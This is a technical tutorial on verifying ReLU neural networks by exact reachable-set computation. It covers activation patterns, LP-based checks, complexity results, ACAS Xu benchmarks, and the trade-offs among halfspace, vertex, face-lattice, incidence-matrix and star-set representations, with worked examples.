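# Exact reachable-set computation for neural networks with polytopes and star sets

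## ReLU networks, reachable sets and the verification question

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. Testing cannot prove this, because a set like "every aircraft between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and closing head-on" contains infinitely many inputs. Exact reachable-set computation passes the whole set through the network layer by layer and returns a geometric description of every output the network can produce from it. The final step is to check whether any of those outputs is forbidden. The method suits networks whose neurons apply the ReLU, the function max(0, x), because such networks are piecewise linear.

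### Layers, input sets and unsafe sets

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers, with no loops back. Layer i has a weight matrix Wᵢ and a bias vector bᵢ, and it turns the previous layer's output yᵢ₋₁ into

xᵢ = Wᵢyᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ,  yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ).

Here y₀ is the network's input and yₖ, the result of the last layer, is its output. The ReLU acts on each entry of xᵢ separately, and each entry is one neuron. Many networks have no ReLU in the last layer, which makes the analysis easier.

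The following network is small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs (a, b) lie in the square [−1, 1]², and it has two hidden neurons and one output:

z1 = ReLU(a + b),  z2 = ReLU(a − b),  y = ReLU(z1 + z2 − 1).

W₁ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) with zero bias, and W₂ is the row (1, 1) with bias −1. At the point (0.75, 0.25), the hidden neurons output z1 = 1 and z2 = 0.5, so y = 0.5. At (−0.5, 0.25), both sums are negative, so both hidden neurons output 0. The last neuron's input is then −1, so y = 0.

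Write F for the function a network computes and I for the input set, which is a polytope: a bounded convex set with flat sides, such as the square above. The reachable set F(I) is the set of all outputs F(x) with x in I. The unsafe set U contains the outputs that the specification forbids, and linear inequalities describe it too. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, state verification as the test

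F(I) ∩ U = ∅.

If the intersection is empty, the property holds. Otherwise, some input x in I has F(x) in U, and x is a counterexample. Sometimes U is a union of several such sets. To show that a classifier labels every input near some image "cat", one has to rule out "dog scores at least as high as cat", then the same for "horse", and so on. Each condition is a single inequality that can be tested separately. Specifications usually describe the violation, not the desired behaviour, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this annual competition follows the same convention.

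### Activation patterns

A ReLU is either on, passing a positive value through unchanged, or off, outputting 0. The activation pattern of an input, also called its path, records whether each neuron is on or off. In the example, all three neurons are on at (0.75, 0.25), all three are off at (−0.5, 0.25), and only z1 is on at (0, 0.5).

For a fixed pattern p, the maximum disappears from the formulas. Let Dᵢ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of layer i that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Layer i then computes yᵢ = Dᵢ(Wᵢyᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), and composing the layers gives a single affine map, F(x) = Aₚx + cₚ. With all three neurons on, the example reduces to y = (a + b) + (a − b) − 1 = 2a − 1, which gives 0.5 at (0.75, 0.25), as before.

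The inputs that share a pattern also form a simple set. Under a fixed pattern the value entering each neuron is an affine function of the network's input, so "this neuron is on" amounts to one linear inequality on x, and "this neuron is off" to the reverse inequality. For the all-on pattern the inequalities are a + b ≥ 0, a − b ≥ 0 and 2a − 1 ≥ 0. The set Rₚ that they cut out is a linear region, and it is convex, as *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves by induction. (An input that puts exactly 0 into a neuron belongs to both neighbouring regions. This does no harm, since on and off both give 0 there.)

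Now the main fact follows in two steps. The part of I inside Rₚ is a polytope, possibly empty, because it satisfies finitely many linear inequalities. An affine map carries a polytope to a polytope. Therefore

F(I) = ⋃ₚ { Aₚx + cₚ : x ∈ I ∩ Rₚ },

a finite union of polytopes, with at most 2ᴺ of them for a network of N neurons. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives a version of the same result for the network's whole graph, the set of all input–output pairs. The union is exact, though it need not be convex, and its pieces can overlap when different regions lead to the same outputs. Usually many patterns contribute nothing. In the example, if both hidden neurons are off then the last one receives −1 and cannot be on, so at most seven of the eight patterns occur.

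The literature also uses "linear region" in a second sense. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes regions that depend on the network's neurons from regions that depend only on the function it computes. In the example network, the points (−0.5, 0.25) and (0, 0.5) have different activation patterns, but the output is y = 0 around both. Exact set propagation handles each pattern separately, so it places the two points in different linear regions.

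### Linear programs, soundness and completeness

A linear program (LP) is the problem of maximizing a linear function cᵀx over all x that satisfy a list of linear inequalities Ax ≤ b. A solver returns an optimal x or reports that no x satisfies the inequalities. Some algorithms solve LPs in polynomial time, and exact verification uses them constantly.

A linear program can show whether a neuron needs a case distinction. Maximizing a + b over the square gives 2, at (1, 1), and minimizing it gives −2, so z1 is an unstable neuron, meaning its input can be both positive and negative over the set. If the minimum were 0 or more, the neuron would be on everywhere. A linear program can also check whether any input with a given on/off pattern is unsafe. Its constraints are the inequalities that define I, those of the pattern, and those of U applied to Aₚx + cₚ. A point that satisfies all of them is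 a counterexample, and if there is none, no input with that pattern is unsafe. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, gives a worst case of 2ᴺ such problems, each with N + p + s inequalities, where p counts those of the input set and s those of the specification. Each problem is easy to solve, but there may be too many to solve them all.

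A verification method is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if it decides every instance, given enough time and memory. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state that a complete solver never answers "unknown" and reports only real violations. Enumerating all activation patterns is sound and complete, at least in theory. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, require all formal methods to be sound but note that a tool may be sound only for an idealized program that computes with real numbers, while the actual machine rounds.

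Many faster methods give up completeness. They compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true reachable set and possibly other points. If the over-approximation does not intersect U, neither does F(I), and the property holds. If it does intersect U, the shared points may be ones the network never produces, so the result does not settle whether the property holds. In the example, z1 and z2 each lie between 0 and 2, so treating them as independent gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 3. The network cannot produce y = 3 from the square, because that requires z1 = z2 = 2 and hence a = 2, which is outside it. A specification that forbids y ≥ 3 would still look violated under the over-approximation.

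### The ACAS Xu networks

Most claims about the speed of exact methods rest at least partly on one family of networks, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft whether and how to turn. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of about 2 GB, then trained networks to reproduce the table in under 3 MB. Because the networks only approximate the table, they may give wrong advice where the table did not. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made the networks a verification benchmark, together with ten properties to check.

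Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them, the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), select one of 45 networks. The other five are the network's inputs: the distance ρ to the intruder, the angle θ to it, its relative heading ψ, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in total, and five outputs, one score for each advisory: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Properties 1 to 4 concern the clear-of-conflict score.

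| Property | Situation | Input limits (feet, radians, feet per second) | Requirement on the clear-of-conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; own speed ≥ 1,145; intruder speed ≤ 60 | At most 1,500 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Same as property 1 | Not the highest of the five |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead, approaching | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; own speed ≥ 980; intruder speed ≥ 960 | Not the lowest of the five |
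| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly | ρ and θ as in property 3; ψ = 0; own speed ≥ 1,000; intruder speed 700 to 800 | Not the lowest of the five |

The network advises the action with the lowest score. Under properties 3 and 4, it must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead. Property 2 requires only that it not rank that advice last when the intruder is far off. Four inequalities define the unsafe set for property 3, one for each of the other scores. Adding ten for the input box and 300 for the neurons gives a tiny LP for each activation pattern, with 314 inequalities in five unknowns.

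A network that violates a written property may still be acceptable in practice. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples to property 2 in 35 of the 36 networks they checked, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. They tested property 1 on all 45 networks, property 2 on 36, and properties 3 and 4 on 42. Later work usually tests properties 1 to 4 on all 45, for 180 instances. ACAS Xu was still among the VNN-COMP benchmarks in 2026.

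### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues proposed the hardness half of the proof, which translates 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT asks for true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each an "or" of three terms. Inputs between 0 and 1 represent the variables, 1 − x computes "not", and 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) computes "or", since it equals 1 when at least one of the three terms is 1 and 0 when all are 0. The network adds up the clause values, and the verification question is whether this sum can reach the number of clauses.

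The original argument had gaps in both halves, NP-hardness and membership in NP. To restrict each input to 0 or 1, the hardness proof required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, but x = 0.5 also passes that test. Requiring the sum to equal ε, for a small ε, leaves only x = 0 and x = 1. The membership proof used the unsafe input as the evidence to check, without showing that such an input can always be written in reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired both halves. They used the activation pattern as evidence instead, since with the right pattern, the rest can be checked in polynomial time by solving an LP. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output.

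*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the complementary problem, proving that no violation exists, is coNP-hard under the same restriction. In practice, a proof of safety has to account for every activation pattern, while a single violating input is enough to show that a network is unsafe.

So unless P = NP, no algorithm, set-based or otherwise, can decide all instances in polynomial time. This is a weak guide to how hard any particular network is to verify. Sälzer and Lange point out that the problem can be solved in polynomial time once the number of ReLUs is bounded, and in practice the amount of computation depends mainly on how many ReLUs are unstable over the input set. For property 3, Katz and colleagues' solver made 52,080 case distinctions across 42 networks, each with 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, conceivable activation patterns.

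For a fixed input dimension d and number of layers ℓ, the number of linear regions grows at most like n to the power (ℓ − 1)d, which is polynomial in n, the maximum number of neurons per hidden layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that enumerating the regions is essentially the best one can do in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (roughly, that 3-SAT needs exponential time). For ACAS Xu the expression comes to 50³⁰, about 10⁵¹. That is far below 10⁹⁰ but still far too many regions to enumerate, and neither bound is much use for predicting how many activation patterns actually occur. One has to run the computation to find out.

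### Where the method came from

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, computed the exact reachable set of a small network. They proved that a ReLU layer maps a union of polyhedra (polytopes, if bounded) to another such union, and built an algorithm that checks every on/off combination of neurons in each layer. Their test network had random weights, three inputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons, which gives 2⁴⁹ (more than 500 trillion) conceivable on/off patterns. The reachable set had 1,250 pieces and took about 21 minutes to compute on a personal computer, or about 12 with four cores in parallel. As a check, they sampled 8,000 outputs, and all fell inside the computed set. Sampling can reveal outputs missing from the set but not points wrongly included in it, so the claim of exactness depends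 on the proof.

The method took twenty minutes for 49 neurons, so it seemed unlikely to scale well to a network with 300. Much of the time went into applying Wx + b to polytopes, and the speed of this step depends heavily on how the polytopes are represented. In 2019 Tran and colleagues replaced the polytopes with star sets, which require little computation for this step, and reported a speed-up of more than 70 times over the earlier approach.

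## Describing polytopes by halfspaces, by vertices and by faces

A polytope contains infinitely many points, so a program has to store it through some finite description. Exact propagation repeats five operations on every polytope it handles:

- Map every point x to Wx + b, the affine part of a layer.
- Cut the polytope with a hyperplane and keep one side, for instance the points with xᵢ ≥ 0.
- Find the range of a coordinate, its smallest and largest value, to see whether neuron i is unstable.
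- Project a coordinate to zero, which is the effect of a neuron that is off.
- Test whether a polytope is empty, for example after cutting it with the inequalities of the unsafe set.

No description of a polytope makes all five operations fast, and most early work on exact reachability looked for one that made the slow operations fast enough to be practical.

### Halfspaces and vertices

A halfspace description lists linear inequalities Cx ≤ d, each of which holds on one side of a hyperplane. A vertex description lists the corners, and the polytope is their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of them. Every polytope has both descriptions, but one can be far longer than the other. A box in n dimensions has 2n sides and 2ⁿ corners. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network therefore need 10 halfspaces or 32 vertices. A 28-by-28-pixel image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten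 digits, needs 1,568 halfspaces or 2⁷⁸⁴ vertices, a number with 237 digits. For other polytopes, the vertex description is shorter. The set |x₁| + … + |xₙ| ≤ 1 has only 2n corners but 2ⁿ sides. Input sets in verification are usually boxes, though, so their halfspace descriptions are usually shorter.

| Operation | Halfspace description | Vertex description |
|---|---|---|
| Map through an invertible W | Rewrite each inequality | Multiply each vertex by W |
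| Map through any other W | Eliminate variables | Multiply each vertex by W |
| Cut with a hyperplane | Add one inequality | Find the edges that cross it |
| Range of a coordinate | Solve two LPs | Read off the smallest and largest entry |
| Project a coordinate to zero | Eliminate one variable | Overwrite one entry per vertex |
| Test for emptiness | Solve one LP | See whether the list is empty |

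The small example network used earlier has an invertible first layer, which sends (a, b) to u = a + b and v = a − b. Solving for the inputs gives a = (u + v)/2 and b = (u − v)/2. Substituting these into −1 ≤ a ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ b ≤ 1 turns the square into the set −2 ≤ u + v ≤ 2, −2 ≤ u − v ≤ 2, a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). In general y = Wx + b gives x = W⁻¹(y − b), so Cx ≤ d becomes

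CW⁻¹y ≤ d + CW⁻¹b,

with exactly as many inequalities as before. The same trick works when W maps into a larger space without merging any points. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network takes 5 numbers to 50, and if its matrix has full rank, one can recover the 5 from the 50. The description then needs 45 extra equations to confine y to the image.

The inequalities for the image are harder to find when a map sends different points to the same point. Suppose the neuron z1 is off. The part of the diamond with u ≤ 0 then maps to the line u = 0, and (−1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) both map to (0, 0.5), so u cannot be recovered from the image. A point (0, v) belongs to the image if some value of u satisfies all five inequalities, so the program has to eliminate u. The classical procedure, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, sorts the inequalities into upper and lower bounds on u. Here the upper bounds are 0,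 2 − v and 2 + v, and the lower bounds are −2 − v and v − 2. A suitable u exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound. This gives 3 × 2 = 6 inequalities in v, which together reduce to −2 ≤ v ≤ 2.

Elimination turned five inequalities into six, although two are enough. Starting from 20 inequalities, half upper and half lower bounds, there can be 100 after one elimination, 2,500 after two and over 1.5 million after three. A program can discard superfluous inequalities between eliminations, but each check requires solving an LP. The same projection is easy with vertices. Setting the first entry to zero turns (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) into (0, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), whose convex hull is the correct segment. The point (0, 0) is no longer a vertex, but keeping it in the list does not change the hull.

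Cutting a polytope with a hyperplane is hard when the polytope is stored as a list of vertices. The vertices on the kept side stay vertices, and each new one lies where the hyperplane crosses an edge, but the list does not record which pairs of vertices share an edge. The program could join every vertex on one side to every vertex on the other, and the hull of the crossing points would still be correct. However, halving the five-dimensional box this way joins 16 × 16 = 256 pairs, of which only 16 are edges. Unless the program removes the surplus points, they multiply at the next cut.

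### The polyhedron method and why it stalled

Xiang and colleagues worked with halfspaces, using a MATLAB package for polytope computations called the Multi-Parametric Toolbox. For each on/off combination of a layer's neurons, their algorithm adds the corresponding inequalities to every incoming polytope and keeps whatever is not empty. With the seven neurons per layer of their test network, that meant 128 combinations per polytope, and the first layer left only 20 pieces. (Their printed formula for mixed combinations omits the projection and lets the negative coordinates through unchanged, though the accompanying figure shows it correctly.)

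An ACAS Xu layer has 50 neurons, so a single polytope would require checking 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵. This is infeasible even if nearly all of them are empty. Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023), in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, ran an implementation of the method on property 1 with a limit of 24 hours for each of the 45 networks, and it finished none of them.

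The other source of delay was switching between descriptions. Cutting requires halfspaces and non-invertible maps require vertices, so polytope software often lists the vertices, maps them, and computes their convex hull to recover the halfspaces for the next cut. Both conversions are slow, partly because the output can be much larger than the input. By the upper bound theorem of polytope theory, a five-dimensional polytope with m sides has at most (m − 3)(m − 4) vertices. That is a tolerable 702 for 30 sides, but in d dimensions the maximum grows roughly like m to the power d/2. Fast convex-hull algorithms exist for two and three dimensions, but *Deephull Fast Convex Hull Approximation in High Dimensions* describes exact computation in high dimensions as an open problem.

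*Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Tran, Musau and colleagues, 2019) presents a later version of the polyhedron method that processes each layer one neuron at a time instead of enumerating combinations. It first solves LPs to find the range of every neuron and skips those that are never negative. Each remaining neuron either leaves a polytope whole or cuts it in two, so a combination that no input can produce is eliminated at the first contradictory neuron instead of being listed among 10¹⁵ others. The method also deletes any piece that lies inside another. Because the pieces are independent, different processor cores can handle them in parallel.

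This was enough to analyze whole ACAS Xu networks. The table lists the six runs, which used four cores. Each network is selected by the previous advisory and a time interval, and its name gives their numbers.

| Property | Network | Polytopes in the output set | Total time (s) | Seconds per polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2-4 | 345 | 4,638 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 2-9 | 188 | 2,138 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 5-9 | 107 | 1,037 | 9.7 |
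| 4 | 2-9 | 16 | 249 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 3-8 | 295 | 3,283 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 5-7 | 34 | 523 | 15.4 |

The property held in all six runs. The last column, which divides running time by the number of polytopes, is the most informative. Each polytope took 10 to 16 seconds on four cores, against about one second on a single core for the earlier method on layers of seven neurons. Deleted polytopes also took time, so the true time per polytope is somewhat lower. The runs were slow because of the operations on each polytope, not the number of polytopes, which was only a few hundred. Each cut adds an inequality, so the lists of inequalities get longer from layer to layer. Tran and colleagues found that the last two layers usually accounted for more than half of the total time, because they receive the most polytopes and the longest lists.

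Checking the finished reachable set against the unsafe set took less than three seconds in every run, so a user can test another property on the same input box with little extra computation. But the two properties tested have narrow input boxes. The paper gives no runs for Properties 1 and 2, which allow the intruder to be at any angle and on any heading.

The method also handled small image classifiers, as long as few pixels varied. With seven pixels of an MNIST image allowed to change by up to 0.7, a network of 141 neurons took 244 seconds on one core and 142 on four. A network of 250 neurons took 685 seconds on one core and 223 on four. A network with 1,000 neurons in two layers did not finish within the ten-minute limit.

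A layer-by-layer method produces no output polytopes until it reaches the last layer, so a run that stops early yields none of the reachable set. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) identifies this problem in most exact methods and instead builds the set one polytope at a time, so a run that exhausts the memory still yields part of it.

### The face lattice

A program can avoid conversions by storing the vertices together with enough structure to cut the polytope. A face is the part of a polytope that lies on a hyperplane touching it from outside. Vertices are faces of dimension 0 and edges are faces of dimension 1. In d dimensions, the flat sides are the faces of dimension d − 1, called facets. The face lattice is the complete list of faces, with a record of which faces contain which. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) uses the face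 lattice to intersect polytopes with the neurons' hyperplanes, which it names as one of the main difficulties for polytope methods.

To see how the lattice helps, take a hyperplane H that passes through no vertex, so that every vertex lies strictly on one side. A face whose vertices all lie on one side survives whole. A face F with vertices on both sides splits in two, and F ∩ H is a new face with one dimension less. An edge that crosses H contributes a new vertex, a polygon that crosses H contributes a new edge, and so on up to the polytope itself, which contributes the new facet. Containment carries over as well: if F lies in G, then F ∩ H lies in G ∩ H. So one pass through the list produces the complete lattices of both halves. The program has to compute coordinates only for the new vertices, by interpolating along the crossed edges, and it solves no LP and computes no convex hull. (A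 vertex that lies exactly on H belongs to both halves and needs separate treatment.)

The five-dimensional box has 243 faces, counting the box itself, and 810 containments between faces whose dimensions differ by one. The cut x₁ = 0 passes through 81 of the faces. A computer can easily handle a lattice of this size. However, a d-dimensional box has 3ᵈ faces, so the lattice grows even faster than the list of vertices. With ten inputs, the box has 59,049 faces and 1,024 vertices before the first cut.

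### The facet-vertex incidence matrix

Most of the lattice is redundant, because the facets and vertices determine all the faces in between. *Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence* (Yang, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more compact structure into exact reachability, the facet-vertex incidence matrix. It has a row for each facet and a column for each vertex, with a 1 where the facet contains the vertex and a 0 elsewhere. For the five-dimensional box, the matrix has 10 × 32 = 320 entries, each a single bit. The program stores it with the vertex coordinates.

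The edges can be read from the matrix, because two vertices are joined by an edge exactly when no other vertex lies on all the facets that contain both. In the box, two corners that differ in one coordinate share four facets, and no other corner lies on all four, so an edge joins them. Two corners that differ in two coordinates share only three facets, and two other corners also lie on all three, so the segment between them is a diagonal.

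The example network provides a polygon to cut. When both hidden neurons are on, the part of the diamond that remains is the triangle with corners O = (0, 0), P = (2, 0) and Q = (0, 2):

| Facet | O | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| u = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| u + v = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last neuron receives u + v − 1, which equals −1 at O and 1 at both P and Q. Its range over the triangle is therefore −1 to 1, with no LP needed, and the neuron is unstable. The boundary u + v = 1 separates O from P and O from Q. O and P both lie on the facet v = 0, and Q does not, so they share an edge, and the boundary crosses it at R = (1, 0). In the same way it crosses the edge from O to Q at S = (0, 1). Each new vertex lies on the facets that the two ends of its edge have in common, and on the new facet u + v = 1. Dropping the column of O and adding the new row and columns gives the matrix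 for the piece where the last neuron is on:

| Facet | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| u + v = 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| u + v = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This four-sided figure can now be cut again. P and S, for example, share no facet, so the line between them is a diagonal and can be ignored in later cuts. On the other side of the boundary, O, R and S form a small triangle where the network's output is 0.

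Applying the last neuron to the four-sided piece gives the outputs 1 at P and Q and 0 at R and S, so this piece of the reachable set is the interval from 0 to 1. The matrix above no longer describes this piece, because an interval has only two corners, but it still describes the input region that produces it. P, Q, R and S come from the inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and the network is affine on the quadrilateral they span. A program can therefore attach the incidence matrix to the input region and store each vertex's current image in the network. Affine maps and projections then change only the images, even when they flatten the output, and the number of dimensions that matter for a cut stays equal to the number of inputs. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, use this link between each output piece and its linear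 region to find the inputs that cause a violation, and then retrain the network with those inputs.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons why the representation is fast. An affine map changes only the vertex coordinates, not the incidence matrix, and the range of every neuron can be read directly from the vertices, where other exact methods solve LPs. Neither property reduces the number of pieces, so they added a filter. Before a piece enters the next layer, the program uses a quick over-approximation to check whether the piece could still lead to an unsafe output, and discards it if not. They report that the combination ran five times faster than exact analysis alone and used half the memory. That gain comes from the pieces the program never computes, so it does not show how the incidence matrix compares with halfspaces.

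### Finding the edges by optimization

Zago and colleagues also propagate vertices but store no matrix of facets. Their algorithm, Exact Polytope Network Mapping (EPNM), recomputes the edges in every layer. Two vertices share an edge exactly when their midpoint is not a weighted average of the vertices that remain after removing one of the two. EPNM checks each pair by solving a small optimization problem with one binary variable, which selects the vertex to remove. The 32 corners of the ACAS Xu input box form 496 pairs, so it solves 496 problems before the first cut. It then computes every point where an edge crosses a neuron's boundary and adds the origin if the polytope contains it. Finally, it groups all the points by sign pattern, applies the ReLU to each group and removes the points that are not corners.

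With a limit of 24 hours per network, EPNM reported that property 1 of ACAS Xu holds for 43 of the 45 networks and timed out on the other two. The whole experiment was written in Julia, including its version of Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, which finished none of the networks on the same computer. The original Reluplex had solved 41, which suggests that the Julia version was a weak baseline.

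A more serious problem is that EPNM is not exact. It cuts the polytope along all the neurons' boundaries at once, using only the original edges. But each cut creates new edges in the cutting plane, and the other boundaries can cross those too. In two dimensions, a layer's two boundaries meet only at the origin, so adding the origin is enough. The paper's worked example is two-dimensional and therefore does not show the error. The method can fail in three dimensions. Let the input set be the cube [−1, 1]³ and let the layer apply the ReLU directly to each coordinate. The inputs with no negative coordinates form the smaller cube [0, 1]³. Of its eight corners, EPNM finds (1, 1, 1), the three edge midpoints (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), and the origin. It misses (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each of which lies where two boundaries meet on a face of the original cube. The hull of the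 five points has half the volume of the true piece and leaves out outputs such as (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which no other piece supplies.

The proof of exactness fails where it claims "by induction" that the corners of each piece come from the original vertices and edges. The computed set can therefore be too small, which is worse than being too large because a missing output may be unsafe. This means EPNM's 43 positive results are not proofs. At least 39 of them are still correct, since Reluplex proved the property for 41 of the same 45 networks. Cutting along one neuron at a time and updating the edges after each cut, which the incidence matrix allows, would fix the error. The corrected program would have to process more vertices per piece, so the published running times are probably too low.

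One of the paper's results still holds despite the error, at least in outline. Zago and colleagues also tried an approximate version that merges all the pieces of a layer into a single convex hull before processing the next layer. They expected it to be faster because it has only one set to process, but it was slower. At the third layer of one ACAS Xu network, EPNM had 149 pieces with 2,502 vertices in total, or about 17 per piece, while the merged set had 313,286 vertices. This is likely because the hull can extend in many more dimensions than any one piece. Each exact piece is the image of part of a five-dimensional box, so it has at most five dimensions in the layer's 50-dimensional space, but different pieces lie in different five-dimensional planes.

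### When vertices are the better choice

Vertices are better when few inputs vary and the program must compute many ranges between one cut and the next. ACAS Xu meets both conditions. Passing a piece with 32 vertices through the affine part of a hidden layer takes 50 × 50 × 32 = 80,000 multiplications, and the ranges of all 50 neurons can then be read off the results. A halfspace description needs 100 LPs for the same ranges, and up to 600 over the six layers. Two varying inputs are easier still, because every piece is a polygon whose edges join consecutive vertices, and a cut adds at most two new vertices. *SyReNN*, a tool for analysing networks on such two-dimensional slices, computes the exact decision boundaries of ACAS Xu and MNIST networks there and plots them without sampling.

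The number of vertices in the initial box depends on how many inputs vary, not on how many the network has. An image with seven free pixels is a seven-dimensional box with 128 vertices, even though each vertex has 784 coordinates. Storing the vertices soon becomes impractical as more inputs vary. With 20 varying inputs, the box has about a million vertices and takes up 170 megabytes, storing only the varying coordinates at eight bytes each. With 30, this single polytope takes up about 260 gigabytes before any neuron has cut it.

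Over-approximation also makes the number of vertices grow quickly, even when the network has few inputs. The usual way to avoid splitting at an unstable neuron is to let its output vary freely within a convex region around the graph of the ReLU, which adds a variable and therefore a dimension. As Yang and colleagues point out, each such step doubles the number of vertices, so after 20 unstable neurons the 32 corners of an ACAS Xu box would become more than 33 million. They designed a separate compressed representation for their filter to avoid this growth.

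For whole images, only the halfspace description is small enough to use, since an LP solver can easily handle 1,568 inequalities. Eliminating variables makes this description impractical, but star sets avoid that step by storing the inequalities and the affine map separately.

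## Star sets and the operations they make cheap

A star set, or star, is a polytope written as the affine image of another polytope. It consists of all points

x = c + Vα  with  Cα ≤ d.

The vector c is the centre, the columns of the matrix V are the basis vectors, and the entries of α are the coefficients that set how much of each basis vector to add. The inequalities Cα ≤ d confine α to a polytope called the coefficient polytope. In a hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network, x has 50 entries but α has only five, one for each network input.

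Every polytope Cx ≤ d is already a star, with c = 0 and the identity matrix as V, so an input box needs no conversion. The centre is a reference point that need not lie in the middle of the set, or even inside it, because the constraints may exclude it.

### Origins in the analysis of linear systems

Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016), in *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems*, introduced "generalized star sets" to analyse systems that obey linear differential equations. The state of such a system at a later time is an affine function of its starting state, so it is enough to simulate the system from the centre of the initial set and from one displaced point per basis vector.

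In their example, a car with a constant acceleration of 2 starts near position 3 with a speed of about 3. After two units of time, the car that started exactly at the centre has reached position 13 and speed 7. A car that starts one unit further ahead ends one unit further ahead, and a car that starts one unit faster ends one unit faster and two units further ahead. Three simulations thus describe every possible state at that time:

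position = 13 + α₁ + 2α₂,  speed = 7 + α₂,

with the same constraints on α₁ and α₂ as at the start. The initial set can be a square or a disc, and the same three simulations serve for both, since only the constraints differ.

Duggirala and Viswanathan allowed any condition on α, so their stars could be non-convex, but they allowed no more basis vectors than dimensions. In *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, Bak and Duggirala (2017) required the conditions to be linear inequalities, which an LP solver can handle, and dropped the limit on basis vectors. They needed the extra vectors because an outside disturbance acts on the system at every time step and adds new coefficients. Their method handled systems with up to 10,914 dimensions, about a hundred times more than existing tools could manage. In a ReLU network, by contrast, nothing new enters after the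 input layer, so exact propagation never has to add a coefficient.

### Deriving the operations

The five operations that exact propagation needs all follow from substituting c + Vα for x.

The affine map x ↦ Wx + b sends c + Vα to (Wc + b) + (WV)α. The image of a star is therefore a star with centre Wc + b, basis matrix WV and the same constraints on α. This derivation doesn't require solving for x, so W need not be invertible or even square.

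To cut a star with Hx ≤ f, note that a point satisfies the inequality exactly when H(c + Vα) ≤ f. Moving the constant to the right gives

HVα ≤ f − Hc,

which is one more linear inequality on α. The program appends it to Cα ≤ d and leaves c and V alone.

Projecting coordinate i to zero is also an affine map. It sets entry i of c and row i of V to zero. Some networks use the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor γ instead of replacing them with 0. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, handle it the same way, but multiply the entry and the row by γ.

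A star is empty exactly when no α satisfies its constraints, which one LP can check. To check whether a star intersects an unsafe set, we intersect the star with all the half-spaces that define the unsafe set and test whether the result is empty.

Computing the range of a coordinate xᵢ takes two LPs. Since xᵢ = cᵢ + Vᵢα, where Vᵢ is row i of V, one LP minimizes Vᵢα subject to Cα ≤ d and the other maximizes it. Adding cᵢ to both results gives the lower and upper bounds.

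### One cut in the example network

The input square of the example network is a star with centre (0, 0), the identity as its basis matrix, and the constraints −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. Here α₁ and α₂ are simply the inputs a and b. The first layer has no bias, so the centre stays at (0, 0) and the basis matrix becomes the layer's weight matrix:

u = α₁ + α₂,  v = α₁ − α₂.

This is the diamond from before, but now the program has no matrix to invert.

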